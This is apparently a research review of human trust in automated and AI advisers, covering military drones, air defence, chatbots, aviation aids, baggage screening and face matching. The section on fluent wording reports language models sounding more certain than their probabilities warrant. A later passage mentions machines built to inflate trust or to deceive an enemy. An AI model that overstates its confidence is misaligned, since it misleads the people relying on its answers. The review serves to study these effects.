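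Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automated detector, right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, helped them with the images, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. To make these predictions, the model used the detector's record along with each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that. With a new rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

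Most participants' trust changed roughly as the model predicted, and Guo and Yang call these people Bayesian decision makers. A second group, the oscillators, had trust that swung widely, and a few participants, the disbelievers, reported very low trust almost throughout. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people who worked with a less accurate detector, which was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time.

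The disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and to expect little of the technology, and they were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Their caution may have been reasonable, since 36 of the detector's 44 alarms were false in the least reliable version. Chung and Yang could predict a person's type from seven traits with 70 per cent accuracy.

### What the model leaves out

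Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability is constant and its results are either good or bad and known at once. Assuming constant ability is a serious problem in war. Suppose the analyst has seen 100 successes and no failures, so that a = 104 and her trust is 0.99. The enemy then starts using better decoys, so the software is right only half the time. After ten more contacts, five of them wrong, her trust is still 0.81, because the long good record that steadied her trust now makes her slow to notice the change.

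The order of events also has no effect on trust in the model, because a and b are running totals. Trust ends at 0.70 whether one failure comes before ten successes or after them. The kitchen study, however, suggests that what people see first influences them more than what they see later.

The model gives every failure the same weight, whereas people seem to distinguish between failures. Everett and colleagues report that trust drops quickly when an algorithm makes mistakes, especially on tasks that people consider easy. If the analyst sees her software label a school bus as a missile launcher, she may decide that it cannot be trusted with anything harder. That would usually be a sound conclusion about a human colleague, but it is less safe about software, which can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at ones they find hard. She might then ignore the software on the difficult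 contacts where she most needs help.

Guo and Yang's model covers a single source of advice, but an operator may have several machines. One bad machine could lower her trust in all of them, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* (Dolan, 2024) reports a US Air Force test of this effect with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, a pilot monitored four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. One drone was faulty in four of the scenarios, but it did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. This result is an example of what Lee and See call specificity. With only 13 pilots, though, the study could have missed a modest effect, and its lead researcher, Joseph Lyons, said that others needed to replicate it.

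### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues studied why people often prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. In three of their five experiments, participants used data from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. The other two used the airline task. A statistical model also made predictions from the same data.

In four of the experiments, the researchers varied what participants saw beforehand. Some saw the model's predictions and the true answers, some made predictions and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. That person was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was an earlier participant.

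People's errors were always larger than the model's, by 15 to 29 per cent on the students and 90 to 97 per cent on the states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments that difference could have been due to chance. Seeing a person's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to choose the person.

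Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, with 1,036 participants, people who had seen both sets of results expected the model to rank about 16 states exactly right. That was too many, but much closer to the truth than the 30 that newcomers expected. Those who had seen both sets estimated the model's average error at 6.5 places and their own at 8.3. The true figures were about 4.4 and 8.3, so they underrated the model but on average still thought it was more accurate than they were.

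Many people who thought the model more likely than they were to get a state exactly right still bet on themselves. Among them, 63 per cent of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster mostly chose the human. An analyst could therefore believe that her software is more accurate than she is, say so in a questionnaire, and still overrule it.

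### When people prefer the algorithm

Other researchers sometimes cite these experiments as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested that idea by giving people identical advice with different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average of other people's guesses. Both labels were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

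Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. In one experiment, the weight of advice, or how far people moved towards it, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. It was 0.37 and 0.21 when participants forecast the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result on attraction, and on average they expected people to give more weight to human advice.

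Even the people who preferred the algorithm gave its advice too little weight, though they discounted advice from other people more. Someone who receives a single estimate from a randomly chosen person should generally move about halfway towards it, and an average of hundreds of estimates deserves more weight than that.

The two teams' results are mostly compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants tended to choose the model when they had seen no results, and that Logg's participants never saw the algorithm fail. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, people's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore probably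 overconfidence in one's own judgement.

Expertise had a similar effect. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The subject also matters, since in earlier studies people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's.

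These conditions do not explain every finding. Logg and colleagues cite research on logic problems in which people kept preferring a computer's arguments after seeing it make a mistake. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds. The conditions still give some idea of who may rely on the software too little or too much. An experienced analyst who compares the software with her own judgement, and has seen it fail, has several reasons to use it too little. A recruit who knows it only by reputation has none of these reasons and is more likely to trust it too much.

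### When outcomes arrive late or never

Dietvorst's participants and the drone operators learned within seconds whether each prediction was right. Commanders often wait longer, and the result they see may come from many decisions and several sources of advice. Parakh and Feigh studied this problem with a naval battle game that 26 people each played six times.

The player commanded a force with an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, she had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send to defend her own carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser, DefenseAI, recommended a number for defence, and another, OffenseAI, recommended a number for attack. She could watch the score change during the game, but she could not tell from it which of her decisions had helped or hurt.

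The timing of the defence affected the result most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas DefenseAI tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. Players who lost therefore had good reason to overrule DefenseAI in the next game, but many left their defence as it was and began attacking later, which made less difference. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and often the wrong adviser.

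The evidence for misplaced blame is indirect. Parakh and Feigh collected ratings of trust in each adviser but did not analyse them, so they inferred blame from changes in play. They acknowledge that a player might have attacked later to keep aircraft back for defence, not because she blamed OffenseAI. The strategy they treated as best was also only the highest-scoring one in the games people played.

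Results can also mislead people about which advisers are better when tasks differ in difficulty. The researchers used well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. Scores were higher in the easy games, so anyone who judged the advisers by the final score would have tended to prefer the poorly trained ones. Commanders risk making the same mistake if they use their best software against their most capable enemies.

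When people learn only some of the outcomes, their trust in the same software can differ depending on which ones they learn. The radar software in the earlier example flagged 18 hostile contacts and 49 harmless ones, missed 2 hostile contacts and correctly left 931 harmless ones unflagged. Suppose a crew see many contacts in these proportions and learn from the results as in the Beta model, with equal weights for success and failure. If they eventually learn the truth about every contact, their trust will settle at about 0.95. If they investigate only the contacts that the software flags, they will see 18 successes for every 49 failures, and their trust will settle at about 0.27. If they investigate nothing and take every label that nobody challenges as correct, their trust will approach 1.

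A crew who know they have learned nothing about the software should keep the trust they started with. Their reliance on it still depends on its reputation and their own disposition to trust, which experience ought to correct.

### Repairing trust

Trust can recover after a failure simply because the system performs well afterwards, though this may take a long time, as the worked example shows. People also differ in how readily they regain trust. Chung and Yang describe a study of automated driving in which a "confident" group started with more trust than a "skeptical" group, lost it more slowly after a failure and regained more of it.

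Designers can also try to repair trust with words. Chung and Yang list apologies, expressions of regret, denials, explanations and promises among the strategies researchers have examined. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could detect an unexpected drop in its owner's trust and respond with such a strategy. But if trust has dropped because the machine is unreliable, restoring it will do harm. Repairs therefore have to be judged by whether people afterwards rely on the machine in the right cases, rather than by whether their trust ratings rise.

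By this standard, an explanation has an advantage over an apology because it can show the user where the fault lies. Suppose the software mislabels a small drone near the ground, and the analyst's trust in all its labels falls from 0.93 to 0.70. Engineers then explain that clutter near the ground causes this error and does not affect aircraft at higher altitudes. If she believes them, she can restore her trust in the aircraft labels to 0.93 and keep it lower only for low-flying drones. This more specific trust should improve how she relies on the software. If the explanation is wrong, however, she will continue to trust labels that are less reliable than she thinks.

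When software expresses regret, the user learns nothing about where it will fail next. A person's regret can be evidence of goodwill and an intention to do better. Software has neither, so if its apology raises the user's trust, it does so by making the software seem more like a person.

Giving users some control is another possibility. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to their earlier experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An air force could, for example, let analysts adjust a threat score within narrow limits. The limits would matter because an analyst less accurate than the software will often make its scores worse.

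People may also forgive a machine more easily if they believe it can improve. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce aversion to them. Engineers can now often fix a fault and release a new version. The old failure is then weaker evidence about the software, but so are the old successes, since the fix can introduce new faults. An analyst who discounts the failure but not the successes will trust the new version more than the evidence justifies.

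## How human-like speech and appearance change trust

A new version of the air-defence software might also present its results differently. Suppose the old version printed a label and a number beside each track, while the new one has a name and tells the analyst in a calm voice that an aircraft is hostile because of the way it turned. Both versions recognise aircraft equally well. If the analyst follows the new one more often because of the way it talks, she will accept more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct labels.

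### Why people treat machines as people

When people see an AI system as a social actor, they judge its competence and character from the same slight cues they use to judge a person, according to Everett and colleagues. Irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead them. Some of these cues are useful between people. For example, a colleague who answers without hesitating often knows the subject, because most people slow down when they are unsure. But software can use the same tone whether it is right or wrong, so the same cue may mislead an analyst about a machine.

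Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers, a finding researchers call "computers are social actors." *Driving With Agents* recounts that people do this without thinking about it. They don't have to believe that a computer is a person. Someone can thank a voice assistant while knowing that it is a program.

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that make people more likely to anthropomorphise. *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) summarises the theory and applies it to soldiers. The first factor is that people know far more about humans than about machines, so they explain what a machine does in human terms. The second is the need to understand and predict the machine. The third is a lack of human company, which people may make up for by treating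 other things as human. A small crew at a remote radar post, using software that nobody has explained to them, would have all three reasons to think of the software as a person.

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* distinguishes human-likeness, a property of how a machine looks and behaves, from anthropomorphism, an inference the observer makes. Designers control only the machine's features, so giving it a face may not make people think of it as any more human.

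### Faces, bodies, names and voices

There is only weak evidence that a human-like face makes people rely on a machine. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies published between 1996 and 2005. Adding a face explained about 2 per cent of the variation in how much people said they liked and trusted a system, and about the same share of the variation in their behaviour. Making the face more realistic improved the ratings slightly but did not change behaviour. Later results are mixed. Several studies, including one with a simulated bomb-disposal robot, found no effect on how people used a machine.

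Carter and colleagues ran an experiment with a simulated submarine periscope. They analysed results from 93 students, who each classified 96 ships by type and heading with the help of an aid called SAM. SAM classified half of the ships correctly. It appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens, but this made no detectable difference to how much they trusted it or how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. The comparison may have been too weak to show an effect, because students who saw the robot did not rate SAM as more human-like than students who saw the lens did.

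The experiment also varied SAM's voice. Some students heard a monotone, some heard a voice whose pitch rose and fell at random, and others heard a voice that rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong. Students found both varied voices more human-like than the monotone, but only the voice that marked errors helped them decide when to accept SAM's advice. On a measure of how well they could tell good advice from bad, where zero means not at all, they scored 2.06 with the monotone, 2.16 with the random voice and 4.54 with the voice that marked errors. Real software can rarely identify its own errors so exactly, so the benefit would usually be smaller.

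Carter and colleagues report that, in an experiment on automated cars, people said they trusted the car more when it had a name, a sex and a human voice. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* adds that they were also physically more relaxed. Neither result shows whether they would have taken the wheel at the right moment. *The mind in the machine* notes that earlier experimenters had changed how robots looked without measuring whether people then attributed human qualities to them.

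People may find a human-like machine more trustworthy and still not follow it more. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment in which students saw invented opinions, presented as those of other participants, in a plain text box or beside a stick figure or an animated character. They rated the animated character as the most trustworthy and competent, but they conformed most to the text box. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement that they believed a robot had prepared. Whether the robot looked human, mechanical or something in between did not affect how far the statement misled them. Giving a police robot a less human face might therefore make officers like it less without making them more careful about what it reports.

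### Fluent and confident wording

A chatbot may have no face or voice, but it writes like an educated person. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* compares such systems to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. Users know on some level that the system is imitating understanding, but its fluency makes this easy to forget.

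A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which is a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how much this limits users' ability to judge whether an answer is right. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read one model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

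People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. Their estimates matched the models' real accuracy much less closely than the models' own probabilities did, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models assigned the right one a higher probability about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, while people rated it more likely to be right only 59 to 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

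The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. People used to a more accurate chatbot would have rated these answers too highly even if their everyday trust was about right. The choice of questions would not explain why people found it so hard to tell right answers from wrong ones.

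In a second experiment, the models' answers began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and included a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in answers that were worded with more certainty or had longer explanations, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An intelligence officer who asks a chatbot about a stack of reports may therefore find three paragraphs of reasons more convincing than one sentence, even when the chatbot has misread the reports.

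People also had little success correcting the models. On the exam questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those same questions. In cases where the wording matched the model's probability, people judged the reliability of its answers better, but their own answers did not improve. They knew that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one. The intelligence officer could look for a better answer in the reports if she had time to open them.

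Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more certain than their probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Once a model has given an answer, it may also produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### Machines that claim to read people

The kind of reasoning described in a machine's explanations can also make it seem human. In a simulated patrol, 118 psychology students each played a soldier checking a motorcade's route for threats with a robot partner. At each of 24 stops, they looked at a street for about 20 seconds, then read the robot's verdict, safe or threatening, and the reasons for it. Half the students read explanations based on physical evidence, such as heat from a possible fire or a weapon-like shape in an X-ray image. The other half read explanations based on people's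 mental states, such as an inference from measured facial temperatures that people were under suspicious stress.

The researchers expected the students to trust physical reasoning more, but average trust was about 3.5 out of 5 for both kinds. Trust depended much more on whether the robot's verdict matched how the street looked. It was around 4 when the robot called a calm street safe or a menacing one threatening, and about 2.5 when the verdict didn't match. Students trusted physical reasoning slightly more only when the robot reported a threat in a street that looked safe. Such a robot could help most in this situation, because it may have detected something the soldier cannot see.

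The kind of reasoning also affected which students trusted the robot. Before the patrol, they had rated their confidence in robots that judge people's emotions and intentions. These ratings correlated at 0.42 with trust in the robot that reasoned psychologically and at −0.10 with trust in the robot that reasoned physically. The researchers suggested that people tend to see a robot that interprets behaviour as a teammate and one that reads sensors as a tool. If they are right, two officers could receive the same warning about a nervous man at a checkpoint and respond differently because of what they already thought of robots.

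The students only rated their trust and willingness to act, so the experiment does not show what they would have done. They also saw only a modest difference between the robots, rating the psychological version 3.24 out of 5 and the physical version 2.81 on how far the robot was making psychological judgements.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that recorded decisions as well as opinions, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 Americans online. Each participant flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried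 and how confident they were.

A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant, who identified the target again, rated her confidence again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed on half the missions, regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants did not know this, and they never learned whether their choices were correct. The robot had told them that its software could process such images, but that it could make mistakes and the decisions were theirs. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

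In the laboratory, some students sat near a life-sized humanoid robot with a moving face and hands, and others saw the same robot projected on a screen. Online participants worked with one of three virtual machines. The first was the humanoid. The second was a device with cameras that spoke the same lines in the same voice. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but gave its verdicts during the missions only as text.

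| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first identification after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

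The robot's appearance made little difference. Students followed the robot in the room no more than the one on the screen. Online, people changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9 per cent with the talking device and 65.1 per cent with the device that used text. Speech therefore had a small effect on these choices, and adding a humanoid body had no clear effect.

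The loss of accuracy in the table applies only to missions on which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people nearly always kept their answer. If their first answers were equally good on both kinds of mission, their final accuracy across all 12 was about 63 per cent in the laboratory and 53 per cent online. The robot's random agreement also did harm by raising people's confidence by about 16 points out of 100. An officer whose software happens to agree with her may become surer without having better evidence.

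Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants' main mistake was probably to assume that the robot was good at the task. Online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and people who believe their partner is better should usually defer when they disagree. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more influenced by it. Participants had no good evidence of the robot's ability, but little evidence against it. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time and made its mistakes independently of the laboratory students would have disagreed with them on about four missions in 12. This robot disagreed on six, a difference few people would have noticed.

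The task mainly tested memory for symbols, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design it to resemble military target identification. A real crew would have training, colleagues and other sensors. It might also be under far more stress, as the researchers acknowledge that their task was not very stressful. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they did not test whether people would have followed a human stranger just as often. Even the least human-like machine spoke at the start, so the experiments also did not test how people would have treated a silent label on a screen.

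### Trust after mistakes

Holbrook's participants never found out that the robot was unreliable. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, especially when people were more uncertain. De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, most of the difference between them disappeared.

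In the Beta model described earlier, resilience would mean that people give a failure less weight. With a weight of 2 instead of 5, for example, the software's first failure would have cut the analyst's trust from 0.93 to 0.82 instead of to 0.70. This would help if the failure was a fluke, because she would keep using good software. But if the enemy had introduced better decoys, she would take longer to notice that the software no longer worked.

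A later experiment casts doubt on the effect. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice went from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence of resilience in any of them. The experiment was small and used a different task, so resilience may still occur under certain conditions.

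A machine's reaction to its own mistake may affect trust as much as how human it looks. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot made an obvious error and responded with human-like expressions and sounds. People judged it more trustworthy than a neutral version that made no error, apparently because its reaction suggested that it understood the error. A designer could use this effect to increase trust in a less reliable machine.

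### Teammates and tools

Johnson expects human-like AI to play a large part in military teams. In the Loyal Wingman project, for example, autonomous drones would fly in formation with fighter jets and defend them. He argues that soldiers will be especially likely to anthropomorphise such machines when their survival depends on the team's solidarity, or when they feel threatened or isolated. Designers have reasons to encourage this, because it can help users accept a machine and cooperate with it. How soldiers see the machine will affect how much they trust it, what they let it do and how far they tolerate its faults.

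Johnson also sees dangers in this. Describing AI in human terms gives people false ideas of what it can do. Soldiers who form attachments to machines might come to treat other people as no more important than the machines, or less important. A military could also train its systems to imitate or hide human traits to deceive an enemy. He concludes that designers should plan for these effects and build machines that behave predictably and make decisions people can understand.

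Johnson acknowledges that much of this argument is speculative, because few unclassified studies examine anthropomorphism in military teams and he relies mostly on civilian research. Experiments support his claim that people readily treat machines as social partners, but Holbrook and Carter found that a more human appearance had little or no effect on how people used advice. His warning about false ideas of AI may be the most useful part for the air-defence analyst. If she thinks of the software as a colleague, she may check it only on the aircraft she finds hard, and so miss its mistakes on the ones she finds easy.

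Calling a machine a teammate may also change how people treat it, but neither the patrol study nor Holbrook's experiments can measure this, because every participant had a robot partner. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* suggests that people trust a human-like agent more, and blame it less, when it is presented as having a low rank. A commander who introduced new software as a junior assistant to keep officers sceptical might therefore make them trust it more. The paper also reports earlier findings that people trust a machine more when its personality, values and style of work resemble their own.

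### Where human likeness can lower trust

People can expect human abilities from a machine that looks or sounds human. Carter and colleagues predict that people will therefore trust the machine more at first, then lose that extra trust with experience. They cite a study in which novices trusted a robot more if it moved its head like a person, but only until they understood what the robot could do. Other studies found that human-like features lowered trust from the start, for example in an industrial robot whose face people found distracting. After a failure, disappointed expectations might even make people trust a human-like machine less than a plain one. But de Visser's experiments suggest the opposite, and the head-movement study shows only that the early advantage disappears.

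A machine may also seem to have the wrong abilities for its job. Everett and colleagues describe a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, who feared AI more when the abilities they expected it to have did not match those the job needed. They also report that people are more averse to machines making moral decisions than other kinds. A friendlier voice is unlikely to change the mind of an officer who thinks no machine should judge whether a person deserves to die.

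That reluctance may weaken when people actually work with a machine. In an earlier study that used written scenarios, people trusted robots less to judge emotions and intentions than to detect physical threats. In the simulated patrol, where people could examine the street for themselves, there was no such difference on average.

Holbrook's participants were somewhat reluctant to kill on a robot's advice. They were less likely to change their minds after identifying people as civilians than after identifying them as enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold fire. But this caution affected participants' choices much less than the robot's disagreement did.

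## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Holbrook's participants could not check the robot's advice, because the picture was no longer on the screen and nobody told them the answer. An air-defence analyst can usually check the software's label by comparing it with the aircraft's transponder signal or a list of scheduled flights. If the software is good, she will nearly always find that the label was right, and over time this makes her less likely to check.

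### How checking lapses

Suppose a check takes ten seconds and the analyst handles 200 tracks in a shift. If the software mislabels one track in ten and she checks them all, she will find about 20 mistakes per shift. If it mislabels one in a thousand, she will find one mistake every five shifts, after nearly three hours of checking. She sees results at once when she attends to radio calls and new tracks, so she gives them more of her attention and checks the labels less.

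The first time the analyst skips a check, nothing bad happens, so she skips the next one more easily. After some months of rarely reading raw radar data, she may read it more slowly and know less about what else is in the sky. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes this danger in medicine, where people who have relied on automation have weaker skills and are not ready to take over when control returns to them. When the software makes a serious mistake, the analyst may not check it, or she may check and not recognise what she sees.

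In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system too little. Researchers used to study it separately from automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They concluded that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention, although it looks more like a problem of judgement. A person may fail to look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, or look at it without taking it in. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

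### An aid that missed six events

In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button when they passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

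Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students who had the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right, so they could have avoided every error by looking at another part of the same screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
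| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions. The difference in missed events is the stronger evidence that the aid changed how people behaved, because both groups faced the same six events. Yet the students with the aid did better overall. Whether an air force should want such an aid depends on how dangerous the events it misses are compared with those it catches.

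The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. People can therefore fail to check a machine even when they underestimate it. However, the more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they tended to make. Students who said it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

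The results only partly fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have kept the symbol on target better than the students without it. They did look at the gauges less, but Skitka found no significant difference in how well the two groups kept the symbol on target, and both groups rated the work as equally difficult. Lost skill cannot explain the errors of the students with the aid either, because the flights lasted little more than an hour in total.

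Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, where a co-pilot shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. Pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no detectable difference either. A rule that two officers must approve a machine's recommendation may therefore protect people less than it seems to, especially if the second officer has other work and each assumes that the other has checked.

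### Steady accuracy, workload and the effort of a check

Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reports that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low. Seeing an aid sometimes perform badly reminds people to check it. Kahn and colleagues interpret the finding as showing that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison does not quite establish this, because the varying aids were less consistent as well as less accurate on average.

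When a system becomes more accurate, its user may catch a smaller share of its mistakes and still let fewer through. Suppose a system labels items correctly 90 per cent of the time and an analyst catches eight in ten of its mistakes. For every hundred labels, two wrong ones will get past her. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, she might catch only two mistakes in ten, but on average fewer than one wrong label per hundred will get through. Her work is then safer even though she has become more complacent, provided that the remaining mistakes are no more serious than the earlier ones.

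Human factors researchers generally believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several things at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, looked for exceptions in 40 studies, six of them from health care. They found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically when the task was to diagnose a problem and the answer was hard to verify. They suggest that the mental load of the decision matters more than the number of tasks. The evidence is incomplete because few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with an automated aid than without one.

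*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. People missed errors that the software did not flag and acted on warnings that were wrong. The researchers expected harder tasks and interruptions to make people do this more often, but they did not. When the software flagged an error correctly, people made far fewer prescribing errors.

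The effort of checking probably explains more than workload alone. Skitka's students could check the aid at a glance, and many still did not. To fully check a chatbot's summary of forty reports, an intelligence officer has to read the reports, which is the work she wanted to avoid. She can compare a few sentences with their sources, but this will not reveal whether the summary left out an important report.

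### Rare threats in baggage

Airport screeners have worked for decades under conditions that discourage checking. Nearly all the bags they X-ray are harmless. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. They also get little feedback, since a real bomb almost never passes through the machine. Many airports therefore insert images of fictional threats into the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners find threats more often and learn when they have missed one.

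*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes systems that mark possible explosives in the X-ray image and leave the decision to the screener. A screener who treats an unmarked bag as safe could make the same error as Skitka's students. The risk is greatest for the devices that are hardest for software to detect. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection*, bomb-makers can build explosives into laptops, phones and chargers that look ordinary on an X-ray, unlike guns and knives, which have well-defined shapes. People also have trouble recognising these devices, so a screener who does check an unmarked bag may still miss one.

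Few researchers have studied how screeners use these systems. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) summarises earlier baggage experiments in which people relied more on automation when they had less time. Time pressure made people worse at searching bags when they worked alone, but not when they had an automated aid. In other experiments, people with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct advice.

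### Matching faces

A border officer who compares a traveller with a passport photograph has a similar task, because few travellers use someone else's passport. In standard tests, people typically make mistakes on 20 to 30 per cent of pairs of unfamiliar faces, and they miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were.

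Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a machine's verdict changes people's judgements about whether two faces match. They asked 376 volunteers to compare 12 difficult pairs of faces, with no time limit, and analysed the answers of 343. Some saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed the label came from either a computer or a human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

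When shown the faces of two different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 25 per cent of the time if the pair was labelled "same", 17 per cent if it was labelled "different" and 19 per cent if it had no label. Labels from a computer and from a human had almost identical effects, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent). People may therefore defer to a machine partly because they have been given an answer at all, and may defer about as much to a colleague.

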